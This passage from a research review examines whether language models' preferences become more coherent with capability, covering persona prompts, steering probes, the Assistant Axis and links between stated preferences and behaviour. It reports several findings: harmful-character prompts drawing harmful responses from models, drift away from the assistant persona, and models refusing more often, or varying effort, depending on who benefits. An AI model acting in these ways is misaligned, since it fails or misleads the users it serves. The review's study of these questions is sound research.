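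Before collecting answers, the researchers should publish the list of models, the rules for handling unusable replies and a single main outcome. A sensible main outcome is the average within-family slope of log cycle probability against log model size, after matching output entropy and checking comprehension. Utility-model fit, lottery error and strict monotonicity could be secondary outcomes, with a correction for testing all three. The researchers should also plan to report the results with each model family left out in turn.

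The table estimates how precisely the main outcome would be measured if the true cycle probability halves from 12% to 6% as models become 16 times larger. It assumes that individual models differ from their family's trend by a factor of about 1.6, and that slopes vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.05 base-10 log units per doubling in size. These are guesses that a pilot study should replace. Each interval is centred on the true value, but a real estimate could fall to either side.

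| Families, three sizes each | 95% interval for the largest model's cycle probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7% to 21% |
| 6 | 2.6% to 14% |
| 12 | 3.6% to 10% |
| 20 | 4.1% to 8.7% |

With four or six families, the interval includes 12%, the value that would mean no improvement. Twelve families would give a little under an 80% chance of detecting the halving. If they showed no change on average, the interval would still rule out a fall of more than about 40%.

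The 12 reasoning pairs would improve on the evidence from *Incoherent Values?*, where turning reasoning on raised strict monotonicity by an average of 11 points across six pairs. The interval around that average runs from −4 to 27 points if the pairs are treated as independent, though they may not be, since three come from OpenAI. With one pair from each of 12 developers and similar variation, the margin would be about 10 points either way. The researchers could compare the base and instruction-tuned models in the same way, after averaging the three differences within each family.

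A test of the capability version of the claim would use 56 models, 36 open and 20 proprietary. If the correlation were again −0.67, its confidence interval would run from about −0.79 to −0.49 if every model were treated as independent, and would be somewhat wider after allowing for model families. The researchers should report this correlation alongside the slope within families. Both analyses should include reasoning mode and use each model's index score from the mode they tested.

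## Whether the preferences belong to the assistant persona or to the network

Even a better estimate of the trend would not show whose preferences become more coherent. One network can play many characters, and a coherence score describes whichever character the prompt elicits. Most of the studies used a neutral prompt, which elicits the assistant persona, the character an instruction-tuned model presents by default.

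Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's preferences can depend heavily on the character it plays. They had a model answer as various US politicians by starting the prompt with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden", then asking the usual question about two outcomes. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13, even though just the opening sentence had changed. The model was probably Llama 3.3 70B, which they used to simulate the politicians elsewhere in the study.

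The 0.98 is also evidence that these characters have stable rankings, because noise weakens a correlation. If shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of the variation in two sets of utilities are real, and the errors are independent, the correlation can't be higher than

$$\sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

A correlation of 0.98 therefore requires at least 96% of the variation in each set to be real. This shows that a network can produce an orderly ranking for characters other than the assistant, but not how often the simulated politicians' choices formed cycles, because an average over many answers can be stable even if single answers vary.

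### Three readings of a rising trend

Suppose that more capable models' default answers contain fewer cycles. There are at least three explanations:

- The network acquires preferences of its own, which influence its choices whatever character it plays.
- The network gets better at playing any character consistently, and the assistant is one of them.
- Post-training fixes the assistant more firmly, so other characters influence fewer of the answers.

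The score alone doesn't show whether the network is playing the assistant imperfectly or slipping into other characters. The cycle probability is 21% if the network plays the assistant imperfectly and picks the wrong option in 30% of its answers, and also 21% if it plays every character perfectly but slips into one with the opposite ranking in 30% of its answers. If either kind of lapse occurs in only 5% of answers, the cycle probability falls to about 5%.

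The explanations do make different predictions about other tests.

| Test | Network acquires preferences | Network plays characters better | Post-training fixes the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Larger ones are more coherent, and their rankings partly survive post-training | Larger ones are more coherent once the text describes a character | Little trend with size before post-training |
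| Persona prompts | All characters' rankings share a common part, which grows with capability | Every character becomes more coherent, and each has its own ranking | Only the assistant becomes more coherent, and the model slips out of other characters |
| Internal probes | A probe gives the same outcomes high scores whatever the character | A probe's scores change with the character | More capable models' internal activity stays closer to the assistant's |

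Existing comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models can't settle the first row, because their results depend too much on how researchers scored the answers. There is slightly more evidence on persona prompts. Qwen3 4B stayed nearly as coherent when Tak and colleagues told it to act afraid, as we would expect if a network can play more than one character coherently.

The results for simulated politicians are also evidence against a large set of preferences that personas share. Even the correlation of 0.13 between the simulated Sanders and Trump need not come from preferences that belong to the network, since almost any two people agree about some outcomes. But results from one model can't establish whether the shared set grows with capability, and an explicit instruction to imitate Trump might hide preferences that would appear under a vaguer prompt.

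### The role-play view

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part, more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has studied a character in advance. The model maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows it as the conversation continues. The writer janus presented a related view in the 2022 essay *Simulators*.

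On this view, a model given a forced choice in a new conversation could still play any of several characters, and repeating the question samples from them. A model could become more coherent because the prompt narrows the range of characters it might play, even if none of the characters changes its ranking of the options. The view also lets researchers talk about a chatbot's beliefs and desires without assuming that the whole system resembles a person.

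Mazeika and colleagues' claim that AIs are acquiring their own goals conflicts with this view. The "Shoggoth" picture, named after a fictional monster, also conflicts with it. In that picture, all of a model's characters are masks worn by a single underlying agent. If that is right, the assistant's answers could be a poor guide to what the agent wants.

One can also object that the distinction matters less than it seems. If a network plays the assistant in nearly every conversation, and the assistant's preferences determine what the network does, the consequences are the same as if the preferences were the network's own. An assistant that valued some people's lives less than others' would be dangerous even if it were only a role. The distinction matters mainly when something makes the network stop playing the assistant, because preferences that belong only to the role should then disappear.

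The role-play view is also hard to test unless its supporters specify which characters a prompt leaves open. Otherwise, they could explain any set of inconsistent answers by adding another character.

### Do several rankings mean several characters?

Chawla and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form, though they don't describe their rankings as characters. They suggest that a language model resembles a parliament, because it learned from millions of authors with incompatible values and from feedback by many people. In their model, each answer comes from one of several rankings, and the probability of picking $i$ over $j$ is

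$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of answers that come from ranking $k$, $\alpha_k$ is the chance that such an answer is a coin flip, and $\theta_{ik}$ is $i$'s score in ranking $k$. With one ranking and no coin flips, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

They tried several rankings because all seven language models violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a single noisy ranking could explain. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

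Chawla and colleagues tested whether extra rankings improve prediction by splitting the pairs of items into five groups, holding out each group in turn and predicting its choice probabilities. Allowing up to five rankings gave predictions at least as good as those from a single ranking in most combinations of model and task. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The paper plots these gains without listing the values, so their sizes can only be estimated from the plots.

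The moral dilemmas best support interpreting the rankings as characters. In the human data, a ranking that favors saving children and pregnant women accounts for 59% of choices, and one that favors saving doctors and executives accounts for 26%. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking has a rank correlation of 0.68 with the more common human ranking. The smaller, older Gemma 3 12B splits its answers between rankings that match neither human ranking.

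This fits the idea that a newer model plays one character more firmly. But the same two models show the opposite pattern on jokes, where Gemma 3 12B seems to use a single ranking and Gemma 4 31B seems to use several.

The results on factual tasks are harder to explain as the work of different characters. DeepSeek-R1 14B has two rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, that put Denver third among 50 US cities by population. Its most common ranking puts Denver 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities, which is a more plausible explanation than several characters holding different beliefs about Denver's population.

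Multiple rankings also can't explain all the violations. The estimated number of rankings was 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task, but all eight had excess violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several rankings and that the rankings still need independent validation.

The study also doesn't show that the rankings correspond to the roles in the prompts. Two of the four prompt wordings assigned a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. The violations persisted within each wording, so switching between roles can't be their only cause. However, the researchers fitted the rankings to answers pooled across wordings, so some of the rankings may partly reflect the prompts.

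A more direct test would be to ask a model many questions in one conversation. A character should keep the same ranking throughout, so if the model's early answers fit one ranking, its later answers should fit it too. Chawla and colleagues' method can't show whether they do, because it treats every answer as a separate draw.

### A probe that follows the character

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B. Each model chose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests. The researchers fitted utilities to these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the network's activity at the end of the user's message.

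Without a persona prompt, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the tasks came from a topic that was not in the probe's training data.

The researchers then changed the activity that the probe reads to test whether it affects choices, which Mazeika and colleagues didn't do with their probes. While Gemma read two tasks, they added the probe's direction to its activity on one task and subtracted it on the other. The chance of choosing a task rose from about 1% with the strongest subtraction to about 99% with the strongest addition. Random directions of the same size had no effect. So in Gemma, the fitted utilities correspond to something that can control choices. The same method didn't work in Qwen.

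Gilg and colleagues tested whether this direction is specific to the assistant by prompting Gemma to adopt six other personas, including a mathematician, a strategist and an evil character. They applied the probe trained on the assistant without retraining it. If the probe could detect only the assistant's preferences, it should predict the other personas' preferences no better than the assistant's own utilities do.

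The assistant's utilities have a correlation of −0.15 with the evil persona's, while the probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.24. A probe trained on any one of the seven personas also predicted each of the others better than that persona's own utilities did. The personas therefore represent preferences in partly the same way, even when those preferences conflict. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, so the probe misses much of what determines its choices.

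Steering gave a stronger result. Across six personas, moving from the strongest subtraction of the direction to the strongest addition raised the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average. The evil persona chose a benign task when the researchers added the direction to that task. This suggests that the direction does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely, since in that case steering should always push the evil persona towards harmful tasks.

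They also measured how the probe scored completed responses to harmful and benign requests. In Gemma, harmful responses scored 4.52 points lower than benign ones for the assistant, but 1.15 points higher for the evil persona. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a text is about, still scored the harmful responses lower under the evil prompt. This suggests that the probe in Gemma detects what the current character favours and not just the topic. The difference reversed only in Gemma at the end of the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, it only shrank.

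These results count against a simple version of the claim that the network has one fixed set of preferences. They fit better with a network that has a general way of representing what a character favours and uses it for different characters. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that all the personas lean towards, as the Shoggoth picture might predict, and found no clear evidence of any. A linear probe could miss such preferences, especially if they affect only a few kinds of task.

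The results also depend on how researchers create the persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe worked better than the assistant's utilities for all 11 characters that other researchers had fine-tuned. In Qwen3.5 122B, the assistant's probe barely worked on a fine-tuned sadistic character, and a probe trained on that character barely worked on the assistant.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller network may encode several characters' preferences in shared representations, while a larger one encodes them separately. If so, Mazeika and colleagues' finding that probes work better in larger models may apply only to the assistant. Testing this would require probes for several characters in models of different sizes from the same family.

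### How firmly post-training fixes the assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped how Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B represent different characters. Each model answered 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. The researchers averaged the network's activity over each character's answers to get one point per character, then looked for the direction along which these points differed most.

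In all three models, this direction had characters such as evaluators and reviewers at one end and fantastical or bohemian ones at the other. The default assistant was near the evaluators' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activity minus the average for the other characters, which gave a similar direction.

Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. The researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 on the instruction-tuned model's answers and found nearly the same main directions. Pushing base models towards the assistant end also made them describe themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. These results suggest that post-training selects and adapts a character from many that the base model can already represent. They don't show that the base model has coherent preferences when it plays one of those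 characters.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the assistant persona. The three models they tested gave harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time when prompted to play a harmful character, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without such a prompt. Ordinary conversations could also move a model away from the persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed close to it when discussing code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

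This limits what Mazeika and colleagues can conclude from their robustness check, which used long passages about fixing software. If GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behave like the three models in Lu and colleagues' study, software is one of the subjects least likely to displace the assistant persona. A conversation with a distressed user would be a harder test.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had changed since the previous turn. Forced-choice studies usually ask each question in a new conversation with the same opening, so they probably measure the model near the same position each time. A high coherence score under those conditions is weak evidence about how coherent the model would be after a long and varied conversation.

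Lu and colleagues' results show that post-training moves models towards one character, but not that it keeps more capable models in that character more firmly. The three models come from different developers and differ in much more than capability.

Their method for preventing drift could help test this. It sets a minimum $\tau$ for how far the network's activity $h$ extends along the axis $v$, and changes the activity only when it falls short:

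$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

If $v$ has length 1 and the minimum is 5, the method adds 3 units to activity that extends only 2 units along the axis and leaves activity that extends 6 units unchanged. With suitable settings, the method reduced harmful responses to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability.

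Researchers could count preference cycles with and without this minimum in models of several sizes from one family. If weaker models have more cycles because they leave the assistant persona, applying the minimum should reduce the difference between weak and strong models. If the difference stays the same, lapses along this axis are probably not the cause. Researchers would first need to check the method in each model, since forcing the activity too far could itself make answers less varied.

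The same models should also answer as several other characters. Some characters have preferences that are easy to rank. For example, a mathematician who always prefers the more mathematical task follows one simple rule, so even a weak model might play that character coherently. Researchers should therefore compare how each character's coherence changes with capability, not which character scores highest. If coherence rises at a similar rate for the assistant, the mathematician and the evil character, the most likely explanation would be that more capable models are better at playing characters. If it rises only for the assistant, post-training would be the more likely explanation. If the characters' rankings also become more alike in ways that their descriptions don't explain, that would be evidence that the network is acquiring preferences of its own.

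## Checking stated preferences against behaviour

Preferences matter most if they guide what a model does, whether they belong to a character or to the network. Forced choices alone can't show whether they do, so some researchers have measured models' preferences and then checked whether the same models write better, give different advice or refuse more often depending on who benefits. Others measure how consistent a model's mistakes are instead of its stated preferences.

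### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman fitted utility functions over outcomes to seven instruction-tuned models, then used those outcomes as prizes. The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on the causes of incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won.

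For each comparison, a model wrote two entries for the same task, one for a prize from the top third of its own ranking and the other for a prize from the bottom third. Three other language models, which weren't shown the prizes, then judged which entry was better. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out that the rankings put people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe.

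The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the judges could detect better work.

| First entry | Second entry | First entry wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize | Low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked prize | Funding for care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Prompt urges the model to try hard | Same prompt without this | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
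| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-ranked prizes made no reliable difference to the model's work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but urging the model to try hard improved it in 25. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-ranked prizes were ties, which the win rates leave out. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce more wins, and letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help.

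An agent that wanted these outcomes would have tried harder. If extra effort raised the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, it would save 50 lives on average when the prize was 1,000 lives. The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, so they were able to improve, but the chance to save 1,000 people didn't lead them to do so. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have followed the instruction to focus solely on the task. Even so, the result is good evidence that a utility function can fit a model's stated preferences well without describing what the model works towards.

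The harmful prizes complicate this conclusion. Models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, as they might if they disliked the outcome. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and didn't use the models' fitted utilities to choose them. Although Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before the comparison, the drop in quality could therefore be a milder form of refusal. The drop still shows that the consequences of a task can affect how well a model does it.

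Utility functions fit all seven models' preferences well, so the experiment can't show whether behaviour follows preferences more closely as coherence rises. Testing this would require running the same experiment on models whose preferences range from incoherent to coherent.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted some kinds of behaviour much better than others. They had five recent models, which they didn't name, choose between 72 possible recipients of donations, two at a time, and ranked the recipients from each model's choices. They then started new conversations in which a user asked for help.

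In one test, the user had won $1,000 and asked which of two recipients to give it to. In another, the user needed the answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage to win a prize, and promised to donate the prize to a named recipient. The questions came from BoolQ, a reading comprehension test. The table gives rank correlations with each model's preferences.

| Model | Recommending a recipient | Refusing less often to advise on it | Answering more accurately for it |
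|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

The correlations for advice are less impressive than they look, because the preference question and the donation question are nearly the same. The preference question was which recipient had the most positive impact on the world, and a model that answers it consistently will probably recommend the same recipient for a donation. The result does show how a biased ranking could affect users, even if the ranking never changes how hard a model works.

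Refusals are more informative, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. However, those recipients may also be more controversial, and developers may have trained the models to avoid controversial subjects. The study measured correlations, so it can't show whether the models refused because of their preferences or because of this training.

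The models' preferences among recipients had a small and inconsistent effect on accuracy. Models B and C were more accurate for recipients they preferred, but Model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between its least and most preferred recipients. Model D tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and this pattern was clearer on a second set of questions. Models A and E showed no significant relationship between preference and accuracy.

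Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools: 53 from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 computer security challenges from Cybench. They compared each model's results for its five favourite recipients with those for its five least favourite and found no significant differences. But each side of the Cybench comparison had only 400 runs per model. If a model succeeded in half of them and the runs were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 7 percentage points, more than ten times Model C's effect on BoolQ. For GAIA, it would be about 4 points.

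Models' effort on longer tasks may sometimes depend on who benefits. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models' persistence at a task that led to a donation varied with the recipient. On the other hand, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated preferences didn't carry over directly to strategic games, where models' choices showed less concern for their partner's payoff and the environment than their answers to standard preference questions did.

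Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences, or that the preferences are only associations learned from text. In the first case, the preferences might affect behaviour again when it's less clear what helping means. They also ask whether preferences guide behaviour more strongly in larger models, but neither their study nor the one by Zhou and Ackerman tests this.

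### The survey behind the hot mess theory

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein argued from behaviour instead of stated preferences that more intelligent agents are less coherent. He surveyed 15 people without telling them his hypothesis. Four listed a total of 60 entities, covering machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence.

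Within every category, entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. The coherence raters were asked both how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining "hot mess", so they may have been answering somewhat different questions.

The survey measures people's impressions, which could make simple creatures seem more coherent than they are. People know many examples of humans and governments undermining their own plans, but few know an insect's behaviour well enough to notice its inconsistencies. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub likes the survey but finds the arguments too weak to support Sohl-Dickstein's conclusions. He thinks asking how much a system influences its environment is more useful than asking how coherent it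 is.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced these impressions with a measurement. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Their score, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

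$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i\text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\text{error}_i},$$

where the sums run over all the questions. It ranges from 0, if the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, if its mistakes cancel out on average. The abstract on the conference page calls this simply "incoherence", which makes it easier to confuse with incoherent preferences.

The calculation is simplest for coding, where a program either passes or fails each automatic test. If a model's programs pass a test in a share $p$ of attempts, then

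$$1-p=(1-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The left side is the error, and the right side is the squared bias plus the variance. With a pass rate of 20%, the error is 0.80, of which 0.64 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance, so error-incoherence is 20%. With a pass rate of 80%, the error is 0.20, of which 0.04 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance, so error-incoherence is 80%. The variance is the same in both cases, but the better model has higher error-incoherence because it has less bias.

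The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticises this property of the score. By this measure, a model with almost no errors can look very incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer looks perfectly coherent. The post argues that a high incoherence score is no reassurance that a model won't pursue a harmful goal. That seems right. A large bias isn't evidence of a rival goal either, because a model that fails the same test every time may just lack a skill.

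### Difficulty, size and length of reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA and real software problems from SWE-bench. They also asked the models about subjects such as being shut down. On a question about being disconnected, which they picked as an example for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every attempt.

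Error-incoherence rose most clearly with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, partly because models reason for longer on harder questions. To allow for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had considerably higher error-incoherence.

This doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes erratic mistakes, because a model may write more on attempts where its answer is already uncertain. Changing the reasoning budget is a better test of cause, and larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that larger budgets give models more chances to correct their mistakes.

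Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones, so variance made up a growing share of the error there even as total error fell. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on hard MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not.

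A small experiment showed a clearer trend with size. The researchers trained networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended closer to the target, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. Because the networks were tiny and had only one task, the experiment illustrates how this difference could arise but is weak evidence about chatbots.

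### Why fewer cycles can accompany more error-incoherence

The same set of answers can become more coherent by one measure and less coherent by the other. In the earlier example, a model ranks the apartment first, the horse second and the kayak third, and follows this ranking with probability $p$ in each pair. If we treat the ranking as the correct answer, we can calculate both scores.

| $p$ | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Cycle probability |
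|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% | 1% |

As the model follows its ranking more reliably, cycles become rarer but error-incoherence rises. In this example, the cycle probability equals the variance, $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence equals $p$, the variance divided by the total error, and it rises because the total error falls faster than the variance.

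The measures can also give conflicting results for a model whose answers never vary. If it always picks the apartment over the horse, the horse over the kayak and the kayak over the apartment, its cycle probability is 100%. Compared with the same ranking, it consistently makes one mistake, so its error-incoherence is zero.

Real preference questions usually have no correct answer, so researchers can measure how much a model's answers vary but not their bias. Fitting a utility function removes much of the variation. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Pooling 20 answers per pair of options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would cut the variance to a twentieth if the answers were independent.

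The tasks also differ in length. Most of the forced-choice trends are based on single-letter answers, often given without any reasoning, while a coding task can take dozens of actions, any of which can change the model's course. To compare the two kinds of result, researchers should report bias and variance separately as well as the ratio, because the ratio can rise even if only bias falls.
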